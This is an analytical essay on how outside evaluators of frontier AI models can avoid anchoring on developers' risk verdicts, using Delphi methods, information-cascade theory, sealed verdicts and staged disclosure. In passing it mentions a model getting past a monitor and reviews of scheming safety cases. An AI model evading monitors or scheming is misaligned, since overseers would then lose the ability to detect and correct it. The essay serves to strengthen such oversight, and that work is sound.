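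The broader evidence favours Delphi. Rowe and Wright's systematic review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), found that Delphi groups did better than simple averages of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and about equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. Its tallies don't show how large the benefits were, and Rowe and Wright warn that the typical laboratory version differs from the original method in important ways.

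Sackman (1974) was much harsher in *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published. He called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires. Rowe and Wright's results suggest that this verdict was too sweeping, but they don't show that every exercise with anonymous questionnaires will work.

If later rounds usually make the group's answer more accurate, stopping after the first would be a mistake. But a more accurate answer can be a worse check on someone else's, just as a watch set by the station clock is a poor check on that clock. The organiser can publish both rounds, so that readers can use the final estimate or see what the experts thought before the feedback.

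### When other people's answers help

Researchers disagree about whether seeing other people's estimates makes a group more accurate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, let 144 people revise their answers to factual questions after seeing either the average answer or everyone's answers. The answers became more alike, but the group didn't become more accurate. The correct answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers, as in the example above. People also became more confident without good reason.

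Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, got a better result by controlling who could influence whom. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group. Everyone in a decentralised network had the same number of connections and therefore similar influence, while one person in each centralised network had far more influence than the rest. People in the control group revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, so the researchers could separate the effect of social influence from that of thinking twice.

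The average answer became more accurate in the decentralised networks. In centralised networks, the most influential person could improve or worsen the group's estimate, depending on their own accuracy, as Becker explains in his dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018).

A Delphi panel resembles a decentralised network because each expert contributes one answer to the summary. Showing the experts only the average answer may not reduce accuracy much. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that accuracy improved by similar amounts whether people saw every estimate or only the average. But if the experts have all read a developer's risk report, the developer has as much influence as the central person in a centralised network. It also has the unusual advantage that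 the panel's answers don't change its own.

Equal influence doesn't guarantee an improvement. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four sets of experimental data covering 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on the group's first estimates as well as on how centralised the network is. If most people start with the same bias, moving towards the common answer can make them agree more strongly on something false, as *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* also describes. *Communication speeds up but impairs the consensus decision* cites a large experiment by Simoiu and colleagues, with 1,000 questions on 50 topics, in which communication helped on some questions and did harm on others.

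Nobody can know beforehand whether the first estimates from a panel of AI evaluators share a bias, which is another reason to keep the private answers. If a serious incident later shows that the panel was wrong, investigators can check whether any evaluator was right in the first round and then gave in.

### Letting the experts talk

An expert who sees only the group's median can't learn from it that a colleague has found an alarming transcript, or that two experts have understood the question differently. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is meant to solve these problems while keeping the private first estimate. Each expert studies the question and privately records an estimate. The group then sees the anonymised estimates and discusses the evidence and the meaning of the question. Afterwards, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines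 these mathematically, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

The IDEA protocol would have helped with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, in which the company followed up only with the five whose answers implied danger. All 16 would have discussed what the question meant and then answered again. Those who first said no would have had the same chance to discover a misunderstanding, and readers could have compared the two sets of answers.

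Dalkey tested a similar sequence at RAND with 23 participants and 20 questions. The participants answered alone, saw the medians and quartiles, and answered alone again. Then they discussed the questions in groups of two or three before giving a third private answer.

| Change in the median | More accurate | Unchanged | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After feedback | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After discussion | 9 | 3 | 8 |
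| From first to last answer | 11 | 0 | 9 |

Discussion changed the median more often than feedback did, but it made the median worse almost as often as it improved it. Dalkey had warned the groups about the usual problems with discussions. The experiment used only 20 questions, so it can't rule out that discussion helps a little or does some harm, but it gives no reason to expect a large benefit.

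Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell in which groups discussed some of their economic forecasts after finishing a separate forecasting exercise. The groups that had used Delphi then made their forecasts worse in seven of nine cases, while groups that had been free to work however they liked improved theirs in six of nine. The Delphi groups' forecasts were already better, so they may have had less room to improve. Campbell also asked the groups for a consensus, which IDEA avoids.

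These experiments may underestimate the value of discussion among AI evaluators. A student guessing the number of telephones in Africa has little evidence to share, but an evaluator may have seen the model get past a monitor that her colleagues thought was reliable, and telling them would give them real evidence. However, discussion can turn a panel of equals into a centralised network if one person does most of the talking. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that discussion is neither always better nor always worse than exchanging numbers, and attributes the conflicting findings to differences in the conditions.

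### When the developer writes the briefing

The private first round protects panellists from one another's opinions, but not from the influence of something they all read beforehand. Dalkey's participants didn't have this problem, because the experimenters gave them no information beyond the questions and the feedback between rounds. We can therefore learn little from his results about a panel whose members have all read a developer's system card.

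The earlier example shows what could go wrong. Suppose that the developer's estimate is 2 points, and that all five experts read it before the first round and give it a weight of 0.4. The expert who would have said 15 now says 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 15 = 9.8. The same calculation for the others gives these results:

| | Estimates | Highest minus lowest | Median | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
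| Round one, no briefing | 2, 4, 6, 9, 15 | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| Round one, after the briefing | 2, 3.2, 4.4, 6.2, 9.8 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Round two, after the briefing | 3.2, 3.8, 4.4, 5.3, 7.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 7.6 |

The panellists followed every Delphi rule. They answered alone and anonymously, and in the second round they again moved halfway to the median. But even their first-round estimates were all below the true value, and they disagreed much less than they would have without the briefing. By the second round, they looked like five independent experts who had largely confirmed the developer's view that the effect was small.

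As with the anchored panels described earlier, this error would remain after averaging the answers or adding more panellists who have read the same briefing. Dalkey observed that a group has at least as much misinformation as any of its members, and here all the members have the same misinformation.

The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case first read it separately, but they were all reading the developer's own account. They still found many faults in it, so a shared briefing doesn't rule out criticism, though nobody knows what other doubts they would have had without it.

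The questions can also convey the developer's view. Even employees who answered Anthropic's survey in complete privacy would first have read that the company didn't expect to see the abilities in question.

### Preparing a neutral dossier

OTexts' *The Delphi method* explains that the experts in a Delphi exercise never meet, so the facilitator is responsible for giving them important information. Whoever does this job can influence the whole panel, so the developer under assessment shouldn't do it alone.

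Organisers of structured expert elicitation, which includes methods such as the IDEA protocol, often prepare an evidence dossier. A facilitator with no stake in the answer collects the relevant studies and data and notes each item's source and weaknesses. The dossier should include evidence that points in different directions and leave out anyone's overall verdict. The experts check it for omissions before they make estimates, and the facilitator sends everyone the corrected version.

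For a biological weapons assessment, such a dossier might contain the model's answers to questions about laboratory protocols, the scoring rules, the results of similar tests elsewhere, and a list of important tests that nobody had run. It would omit the developer's statement that the model gives amateurs no meaningful help. The list of missing tests matters because the developer's choice of tests would still frame the risk for evaluators who hadn't seen its conclusion.

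Neutral editing also can't fix a biased selection of evidence. The developer has most of the transcripts and logs, and if it gives the facilitator only a few favourable examples, her dossier will be one-sided however carefully she summarises them. She needs to be able to choose from the full set, or at least draw a random sample from it.

Even a good dossier makes the experts' errors more alike, because they all rely on the same incomplete evidence. That may be acceptable if they would otherwise know too little to make a useful estimate. A Delphi organiser could measure the dossier's effect by adapting a method from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised to study informed public opinion. In those polls, organisers survey people before sending them balanced briefing materials and again after they have discussed the issue. The Delphi organiser could ask the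 experts for one estimate before they open the dossier and another after they have read it, but before they see any feedback. The difference would show how far the dossier had moved each expert's estimate.

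## How does the order of assessments create an information cascade?

External evaluators of an AI model often report one after another, unlike the members of a Delphi panel, and the later ones can read the earlier verdicts. Their eventual consensus can then depend heavily on who reported first, even if they all reason perfectly.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, used the term "information cascade" for a situation in which someone who has seen other people's choices does best to follow them, whatever her own evidence shows. Banerjee (1992) independently reached a similar conclusion in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. Each person has a good reason to follow, because the others may know something she doesn't, but the group does worse than it could have. In one of Bikhchandani and colleagues' examples,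 a journal referee learns that two other journals have already rejected a paper. She will lean towards rejecting it too, although the second journal's referee may have relied on the first's decision.

### Why the third assessor ignores her own test

Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Several assessors examine it in turn. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer with probability 2/3, and the tests err independently. Each assessor hears the earlier verdicts but not the earlier test results. She then announces "safe" or "unsafe", whichever she thinks is more likely, and tosses a coin if she thinks they are equally likely.

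1. The first assessor has only her own test, so she goes by it. Everyone who hears her verdict can work out what her test showed.
2. If the second assessor's test agrees with the first verdict, she repeats it. If her test disagrees, the two tests cancel out and she tosses a coin.
3. Suppose the first two both said "safe", but the third assessor's test points to danger. She asks how often she would hear those two verdicts in each case. If the model is safe, the first assessor says "safe" with probability 2/3. The second then does so with probability 5/6, because her test agrees two-thirds of the time and the coin favours "safe" in half of the other cases. Multiplying gives 5/9. If the model is unsafe, the same reasoning gives 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The two verdicts therefore favour "safe" by 5 to 2. Her own test favours "unsafe" by 2 to 1, so the combined odds are 5 to 4 in favour of "safe". She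 thinks there is a 56% chance that the model is safe, and says so.
4. The third assessor would also have said "safe" if her test had agreed, so her verdict reveals nothing about it. The fourth assessor faces the same odds of 5 to 2 and makes the same choice, and so does the hundredth.

Someone who hears ten verdicts of "safe" in a row has therefore learned only what the first two revealed, and should put the chance that the model is safe at 5/7, or 71%. If she treated the verdicts as ten independent tests, she would calculate odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of safety.

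If the first two assessors disagree, their tests must have given opposite results. The third assessor is then in the same position as the first, and the process starts again.

### How often the cascade is wrong

The chance of a wrong cascade follows from the same figures. The first two assessors both give the right answer with probability 5/9, both give the wrong one with probability 2/9, and disagree with probability 2/9. If they disagree, the next two assessors face the same probabilities. Right and wrong cascades therefore occur in the ratio 5 to 2, so the chance of a wrong one is 2/7, or about 29%. After four assessors, there is only a 5% chance that no cascade has begun.

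For comparison, the assessors could instead submit sealed verdicts, which nobody opens until all of them are in, and let the majority decide.

| Arrangement | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One assessor | 33% |
| Any number in sequence, once a cascade has begun | 29% |
| Majority of three sealed verdicts | 26% |
| Majority of five sealed verdicts | 21% |
| Majority of nine sealed verdicts | 14% |

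A hundred assessors in sequence therefore do worse than three who can't hear one another. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research, contrasts this with a group whose members can see one another's evidence, which eventually settles on the right answer. The survey shows that when people see only one another's choices, the group gets less than half of the possible improvement over a single judge. In this example, the error falls by about 5 points out of a possible 33, or about a seventh of the possible improvement.

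The 29% rate of wrong cascades assumes that a tied assessor flips a coin. If she always sided with her own test instead, the second verdict would always reveal the second test's result, and wrong cascades would occur only 20% of the time. Even then, a sequence of any length would be only about as good as five sealed verdicts.

### When the developer speaks first

The developer often gives the first verdict, and it wants the answer to be "safe". Suppose its tests, like everyone else's, are right two-thirds of the time. It says "safe" whenever its tests point that way, and also half the time when they point to danger. It then approves 5/6 of safe models and 2/3 of unsafe ones, so its approval favours "safe" by only 5 to 4, whereas an honest developer's would favour it by 2 to 1. An evaluator whose own test points to danger should multiply 5 to 4 by 1 to 2, which gives odds of 5 to 8, and say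 "unsafe".

More generally, if a developer whose evidence points to "unsafe" still says "safe" with probability s, its approval favors safety by odds of (2 + s) to (1 + 2s). At s = 1 the odds are even, so the evaluator should ignore the approval. She shouldn't discount a verdict of "unsafe", because the developer never gives one against its own evidence.

The next table shows the chance that a sequence of evaluators will settle on "safe" when the developer has called an unsafe model safe.

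| How evaluators treat the developer's approval | Chance of settling on "safe" |
|---|---|
| As an honest verdict | 76% |
| As one that is sometimes, but not always, against its evidence, and they discount it correctly | 43% |
| As worthless, because the developer always says "safe" | 29% |

Correct discounting helps a great deal, but the middle figure is still surprisingly high because a single mistaken evaluator can start a wrong cascade. The discounted approval is too weak to overrule the first evaluator's test. But if that test is wrong and she also says "safe", the second evaluator must weigh two approvals against her own contrary test, and the odds are again 5 to 4 for "safe". If the first evaluator is right but the second errs, their verdicts cancel and the process starts again. The chance x of a wrong cascade therefore satisfies x = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3)x, which gives 3/7. The chance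 that evaluators wrongly fail a safe model is only 1/7, so the developer's approval makes the more dangerous error the more likely one. These figures assume that evaluators know s, but in reality they would have to guess it, perhaps from how often the developer's past assurances held up.

A developer's better information can make the final verdict less accurate, even if the developer is honest. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that if the most accurate person decides first, everyone else follows. Suppose the developer is right 70% of the time and the evaluators' tests are right 67% of the time. If the first evaluator's test contradicts the developer's verdict, the odds are still 7 to 6 that the developer is right, so she repeats the verdict. Every later evaluator does the same, and they are all wrong 30% of the time. If the developer were right only 65% of the time, the first evaluator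 would trust her own test instead. More evidence would come out before a cascade began, and the final verdict would be wrong only about 24% of the time.

If a developer were right 90% of the time, its evaluators would do well to follow it, and the group's error rate would fall to 10%. But their agreement would add no evidence that the developer was right, because they would have agreed whatever they found.

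### Do people follow as the theory predicts?

Anderson and Holt tested the theory in 1997 with an experiment similar to the example above. They randomly chose one of two containers. One contained two balls marked A and one marked B, and the other contained two marked B and one marked A, so a private draw pointed to the right container two-thirds of the time. Participants took turns drawing a ball and announcing which container they thought it came from, and they earned money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses were uneven enough to start one.

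Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the result. They again observed substantial cascades when they rewarded people for conforming, a version modelled on proceedings in which people have an incentive to write reports that match others'. That version may be closer to the position of an evaluator who expects trouble if she contradicts a published report.

Later work shows that people follow others less readily than the theory predicts. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments and found that the average participant contradicted her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. A perfectly rational participant would do so at any odds above 1 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most participants didn't do it.

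In a comment on the paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argued that Weizsäcker had exaggerated people's bias towards their own evidence. He had estimated the reliability of the private signals from the data, although the experimenters had set it and told the participants what it was. Using the true values and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues still found a bias, but a smaller one. People followed others in 60% of the cases in which they should have, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and trusted their own signal in 92% of the cases in which they should have. They started to follow others when the chance that their own signal was wrong reached about 61%, rather than the 68% Weizsäcker had found.

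By either estimate, the third assessor in the example would probably have stuck to her own test, since she saw only a 56% chance that it was wrong. Her verdict would have been slightly less accurate, but it would have given later assessors new evidence. If every assessor demanded odds of more than 2 to 1 before contradicting her own test, a cascade would need a lead of three verdicts, and only one in nine cascades would be wrong. Evaluators who stick to their own tests may therefore be more useful as a group, even though each is less accurate. They would also need to say that they had relied on their own tests, so that readers would know how much weight to give their agreement.

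Some people make the opposite mistake. In an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, each participant estimated the sum of her own signal and all the earlier participants' signals. She could see the earlier estimates, and the last one already included all the earlier signals, so she only had to add her own. About 75% did so. The other 25% overlooked that the earlier estimates repeated the same signals, which led to too much imitation, although the overall loss was mild.

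Cascades may also occur outside the laboratory. A survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues cites research on patients who refused good kidneys for transplant because others ahead of them in the queue had done so. It also cites a field experiment in which professional traders in Chicago followed other people's mistakes against their own signals. The experiment is stronger evidence because it is harder to know what each kidney patient would have decided alone.

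### Cascades and anchoring

An evaluator who follows an earlier verdict isn't necessarily anchored on it. The third assessor gave the earlier verdicts exactly the weight they deserved, and her own test correctly lowered her estimate that the model was safe from 71% to 56%. The harm came from the verdict she had to give, which was too coarse to show that change. Anchoring, by contrast, is an error in the estimate itself. A dice throw could anchor the German lawyers, but it can't start a cascade among rational people because it gives them no relevant information.

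An assessor in a cascade can still report accurately what her own test showed, but an anchored assessor may not be able to if the earlier verdict changed which transcripts she noticed or how she read them.

Reasonable deference to an earlier assessment can look the same from outside as anchoring on it. In the Mayfield case, the court's expert, Kenneth Moses, moved towards the FBI's view. Giving weight to a respected laboratory's opinion could have been reasonable, but if that opinion also made him see ambiguous marks as matches, he was anchoring.

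Anchoring also makes a cascade worse. Suppose the first verdict makes an ambiguous result look reassuring to the second assessor, who sincerely reports that her test supports that verdict. Later assessors will treat her report as new evidence, even though much of it reflects the first verdict.

### Publishing evidence and confidence

A cascade depends on assessors reporting a one-word verdict and leaving out most of what they know. In the example, if each assessor published her test result, the fifth could weigh five results and would be wrong 21% of the time, the same as a majority of five sealed verdicts. The error would keep falling as more assessors joined. Even an assessor who said "safe" when her own test indicated otherwise would give later assessors that test result to use.

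Reporting probabilities can also prevent a cascade. Suppose the first two tests pointed to safety and each assessor reports a probability. The third will say 89% if her test agrees and 67% if it doesn't, so the fourth can tell what her test showed. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, they generally converge on the right one. A coarse scale brings the problem back. If assessors can only say "probably safe", "uncertain" or "probably unsafe", both 89% and 67% may be reported as "probably safe".

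METR's reviews contain pages of reasoning and some of its own test results, so a second evaluator who read one carefully could learn much more than the fact that METR agreed with the developer. A customer or journalist who reads only that an evaluator found the risk "very low" sees a conclusion without the reasons for it, as the third assessor does.

Evidence published later can also break a cascade that has already started, because the cascade rests on little evidence. In the example, a public test that pointed to danger would make the next assessor go by her own result again, even if it were slightly less reliable than one private test, and no matter how many people had said "safe". Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much public releases of evidence help when each private signal is right 75% of the time and 1,000 people decide in turn. With no public evidence, the group ends in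 the right cascade 81% of the time. An average of one release raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

They also found that releasing noisy evidence before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off. The first person may then rely partly on the public evidence, so others learn less about her own evidence from her choice. A system card with little detail, published before the first outside test, could have this effect on the evaluators who read it. Publishing all the evidence can prevent a cascade, but evidence usually comes with someone's framing, so it can also expose every later evaluator to the same choice of threats and tests.

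### Sealed verdicts

Simultaneous submission prevents assessors from copying one another. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of the many southern US states that agreed to hold their presidential primaries on the same date, "Super Tuesday", to try to avoid the effects of voting one after another. They also suggest that a patient seeking a second opinion might do well to withhold the first opinion from the second doctor.

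Sealing evaluators' verdicts doesn't help if they have all already seen the developer's. Suppose an honest developer has told five evaluators that its model is "safe" because its tests misled it, and that its tests and theirs are equally reliable, each giving the right answer with probability 2/3. An evaluator whose test correctly indicates danger then has equal evidence for both verdicts and picks one at random. Each evaluator therefore says "safe" with probability 2/3, and the majority of the five sealed verdicts is wrong 79% of the time, compared with 21% if they hadn't known the developer's verdict. If the developer were clearly more accurate than the evaluators, they would all repeat its verdict. Evaluators could avoid this by reporting what their own evidence shows separately from their overall conclusion.

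Sealing the verdicts also prevents an evaluator who finds a weakness from telling the others to look into it before they finish. Opening the verdicts and then allowing a second round, as the Delphi method does, recovers some of the benefit of sharing findings, but errors that come from shared tests remain in both rounds.

A neutral third party can hold the verdicts in escrow until all have arrived, so that nobody sees one early. A cryptographic commitment, like the one Pardasani and Singh proposed for AI graders, prevents early looks without a trusted third party. Each evaluator publishes a coded fingerprint of her verdict before revealing the verdict itself. She must add a long random string to the verdict before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise anyone could compute the fingerprints of "safe" and "unsafe" and see which one she had published.

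Both methods stop an evaluator from changing her recorded answer after she has seen the others', but neither can show that she hadn't heard them privately beforehand. With a commitment, she could also commit to both verdicts and reveal only the convenient one, or refuse to reveal anything if the result embarrassed her. A public register with one entry per evaluator would close the first loophole. Escrow closes the second if the holder must release every verdict on a fixed date.

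### The most junior first

If people have to speak in turn, the order can at least limit the influence of those with the most authority. The US Articles of War of 1806 required members of a court martial to vote beginning with the youngest in commission, the officer who had held a commission for the shortest time. Junior officers therefore couldn't repeat their superiors' votes. US military law now requires a secret written ballot, which also keeps junior officers from following one another.

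Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that, even without fear of superiors, it may be best for the least accurate people to decide first, because a better-informed person who comes later can break a cascade. In the example, anyone whose own test is right more than 5/7 of the time will trust it over any number of earlier verdicts.

Suppose several junior assessors, each right 2/3 of the time, have formed a cascade, and a senior one, right 75% of the time, speaks last. She will go by her own test, so her verdict is no more accurate than if she had spoken first, but readers learn more. If she agrees with the juniors, the chance that they are all correct is 88%. If she disagrees, the chance that she is correct is only 55%, which is a reason to keep investigating. If she had spoken first, the juniors would all have followed her, and readers would have had a unanimous panel that was right 75% of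 the time, with no way to tell when it was wrong.

When juniors give their verdicts before the senior, they can still copy one another, and they may try to guess what she thinks. Hearing their verdicts first could also anchor her.

In AI evaluation the developer usually has the most evidence, so by this reasoning it should give its verdict last. In reviews of risk reports, it gives its verdict first. Bikhchandani and colleagues doubted that an order running from least to most accurate would arise by itself. When people can choose when to decide, those with the best information lose least by deciding early, and everyone else gains by waiting for them. An evaluator who can wait for the system card has the same incentive to wait, so a rule would have to require evaluators to give their verdicts first.

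## Can AI evaluators be blinded without losing what they need to know?

Requiring evaluators to give their verdict before hearing the developer's would do harm if it left them knowing too little to test the model well. A second reader of a mammogram can work without knowing the first reader's conclusion because the image contains most of what she needs. An AI evaluator also needs to know which prompts, tools and settings to use, since these affect how well the model performs, and the people who know most about them work for the developer.

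### The case for reading first

Poor elicitation is the most serious danger of working blind. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, warns that weak elicitation can lead to significant errors about what a model can do. If a prompt doesn't suit a model, a low score is weak evidence of how the model would do with a better one. The developer has spent months learning which prompts and tools work. A blinded evaluator has to rediscover this, and whatever she misses will usually make the model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is.

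All blind evaluators may share this error, so averaging their estimates won't remove it. In the earlier laboratory example, an anchored evaluator reported 8 percentage points when her own tests indicated 12. Suppose 12 is the true figure, and a blind evaluator who doesn't know how to get the best out of the model finds only 6. The first estimate is 4 points too low because of anchoring, and the second is 6 points too low because of ignorance. If anchoring causes a 4-point error, reading first is better whenever ignorance would cause a larger one.

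Evaluators are also short of time. Kalkar and colleagues call the deadlines that developers have reportedly imposed "razor-thin". An evaluator with five working days might spend two of them finding out why a tool keeps crashing, when one of the developer's engineers could have explained the problem in a minute.

Some of a blind evaluator's work will also repeat the developer's. Repeating a test can be worthwhile because the first result may be wrong, but she will repeat tests by accident, not because she doubts the results. An evaluator who knows what the developer has tested can start with what it hasn't. Few organisations can do this work, and Charnock and colleagues expect that embedded assessments may draw their staff away from testing models before release.

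Some flaws are visible only to people who know the developer's internal systems. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer's records might show that it tested a monitor only against weak attacks, or left out part of the system. Logs of past incidents can help evaluators decide which safeguards to attack and which staff to interview. METR reported that at least one weakness it found while working inside Anthropic in 2026 would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

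These are the main reasons Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work. They also want developers to grant any further request for information unless they give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing.

They accept that working closely with a developer for a long time could threaten an evaluator's independence. As one safeguard, they suggest that colleagues from the evaluator's organisation who are not embedded review the findings from time to time. Such a reviewer hasn't spent months hearing the developer's staff explain themselves. But if she starts with the embedded team's findings, the developer's view can still reach her second-hand, much as the prosecutor's demand reached the German judges through the defence lawyers. She would be a better check if she first examined a sample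 of the underlying evidence and recorded her own opinion of it. That could be difficult at Anthropic, where, according to Clubic, METR researchers outside the embedded team have no access to the team's work.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between evaluations meant for confirmation, supplementation and robustness, and how much it helps to read the developer's conclusions first depends on the purpose. An evaluator has to read a claim to confirm it. A specialist who supplements the developer's work by designing a test loses little by reading any of that work beforehand. Early reading does the most harm in robustness evaluations, where the evaluator's job is to bring an independent method.

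### Changing the order of disclosure

These arguments show that an evaluator needs the developer's knowledge, but not that she needs its verdict before forming her own. She can learn which prompts work and how the monitors operate without seeing the developer's scores or risk estimate. She can see those after she has recorded her own judgement. Forensic laboratories use the same idea in sequential unmasking.

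*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers start by mapping their own risk pathways. This lets them check whether the developer has missed a route to harm. It also helps them judge how much rigour to demand, since a system that could plausibly cause a disaster needs a stronger argument than one that couldn't.

The team also suggests that reviewers judge the residual risk (the risk that remains after the developer has answered what objections it can) before they read the developer's own assessment of it. Ideally, reviewers would also identify the weakest parts of the safety case before reading which parts the developer considers weakest. Otherwise, they may focus on the parts the developer named and neglect weaker ones.

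A reviewer can't be blinded to a safety case's argument, because she has to read it to find its weak points. She will also learn the developer's overall verdict, because the case is an argument for it. But she can postpone reading how confident the developer is, which doubts it has accepted, and why it considers them tolerable.

The team developed this advice from experience and didn't test it. Its members read Google's case before mapping their own pathways, and Google hadn't published a confidence assessment that they could have delayed reading. They also saw an advantage in reading the case early. If they had been in closer contact with Google, they could have rejected the case over problems they found very soon, and asked for the missing analyses before spending more time on it. Someone who takes no part in the judgement could instead check that the file defines the harm, describes the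 system and includes the supporting analyses, and send it back if it doesn't.

### One evaluation in seven steps

The following sequence combines the DeepMind reviewers' advice with methods from forensic science and the Delphi method, but it is not an existing standard. Suppose a developer asks a team of evaluators how much its new model would help an amateur complete a dangerous laboratory protocol. A custodian who works for neither side holds the developer's files and releases them in order.

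1. The team learns what the model is for, who will be able to use it and which tools it will have. The team then writes its own threat model and test plan, and states which results it would consider dangerous. It decides to consider trained biologists as well as amateurs. The custodian dates and stores this document.
2. The custodian releases technical information, such as suitable prompts, tool settings and known faults, along with a list of the tests the developer has run. She removes scores and any comments on how well the model did. The team learns that the model does better when it can check its own work, so it changes its test plan and logs the reason.
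3. The team tests the model. The developer's engineers answer written questions about how the model works, but not about how it scored in the developer's tests.
4. The team records a provisional judgement that the model adds 12 percentage points to an amateur's chance of success, with a plausible range of 6 to 18. It also notes the weakest parts of its own evidence. The custodian seals this judgement.
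5. The custodian opens the developer's results, its reasoning and its estimate of 2 points. From now on, the team can ask the developer's staff anything.
6. The team reconsiders its judgement and logs every change with a reason. The developer's transcripts help it discover that its own automatic grader has been passing incomplete answers. Correcting this lowers the estimate from 12 to 9. The team also finds that the developer tested the model without web search, which customers will have, so it sees no reason to move closer to 2.
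7. The team publishes both judgements and the log in one report, after the developer has redacted confidential details.

The team's estimate was 10 points from the developer's, and the team moved it 3 points closer. This gives the developer's estimate a weight of 0.3, close to what people give to advice in experiments. Readers can't tell from the weight alone whether the team was right to move, but according to the log, the whole change was due to a grading fault, which another evaluator could check by marking the answers again. If the only explanation logged were "further discussion with the developer", readers would have reason to be suspicious.

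If the team had read the developer's estimate on the first day and given it a weight of 0.4, it would have reported 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2, even if it had found the grading fault. Readers would have seen only the 6.2 and couldn't have told how much of it came from the team's own tests.

Parts of this sequence already appear in official guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they start, and to report it. If they adjust their prompts or scoring as they go, they should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. But the guidance covers only automated tests and leaves out how to interpret results, where the developer's conclusion may do the most harm. It also suggests that evaluators consider whether others have reported results on the same test, since these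 can help validate their own. In the sequence above, the team would leave that comparison until step 5.

The seal in step 4 protects the team's judgement only if the developer can't watch the team form it. A developer that hosts the model may be able to read the evaluators' questions. If it saw that the results looked bad, it could start arguing with the team before the team had recorded anything. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators and developers need privacy from each other, and that current methods protect evaluators' privacy particularly poorly.

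Embedded evaluators are even more exposed, because the developer may control their equipment and monitor their work. To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, activity logs and checks on material that leaves the building, any of which could reveal a provisional judgement to the developer. They warn that too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine the assessment, and mention escrow as a way to hold the notes securely. Evaluators could also send out a cryptographic hash of their judgement without disclosing anything confidential.

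### What evaluators already know

Once a developer has published its system card, it is too late to hide the card's conclusions, so the sequence works best before a model's release. A team that starts later could look for members who haven't read the card and ask them to declare what they have read or heard. If the model is well known, though, most qualified people will have heard something about the conclusions.

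Evaluators can also infer the developer's verdict from the release, because a developer that sells a model presumably considers its risk acceptable. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 when the public was already using the model, so no custodian could have hidden Anthropic's general view. But an evaluator who knows only that general view has no figure to anchor on and hasn't absorbed the developer's reasons, so hiding both could still be worthwhile.

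Evaluators also remember earlier models. A team that found little risk in a developer's last three models will expect to find little in the fourth. Part of this expectation is justified because successive models often resemble one another, so discarding it would waste evidence even if evaluators could do so. In step 1, the team could write down what it expects to find and why, so that readers can see where it started. Charnock and colleagues also discuss rotating evaluators between reviews, which would bring in people with weaker expectations but less knowledge of the developer's systems. A mixed team could have newcomers write the threat model and leave elicitation to people who have tested the earlier models.

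This difficulty is greater with former employees of the developer. They may know better than anyone how to get the best performance from its models, but they may also have helped write the threat model that the team is supposed to question. Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical to exclude everyone with past ties to a developer, because too few people have the expertise. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between the industry and auditing.

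A cooling-off period weakens old loyalties and makes remembered scores less relevant, but someone who spent years thinking about risk in the developer's terms won't stop doing so after twelve months. A former employee could help with the tests in step 3 without working on the threat model or the provisional judgement.

### Cost and consent

The DeepMind review took about four person-months, or roughly 80 working days. If staged disclosure added ten days (an invented figure) for writing, redaction and record-keeping, a review of that size would take about an eighth longer. A team with only five days to test a model wouldn't have time for the extra work.

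But the team can write a threat model and read about prompts and tools without access to the model. If the developer sends the technical information a few weeks early, the team can finish the first two steps before its five days begin. It then needs perhaps an hour at the end to record its judgement before opening the developer's results. Early disclosure would also save the time that evaluators now lose to technical problems. A short testing window is therefore a reason to share technical information sooner, but it doesn't justify including the developer's safety conclusions.

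If the evaluation team has no time to repeat a developer's test, it can grade a random sample of the developer's transcripts with the scores hidden. This is quicker and shows whether the developer graded fairly, but it can't show what the model would have done with better prompts.

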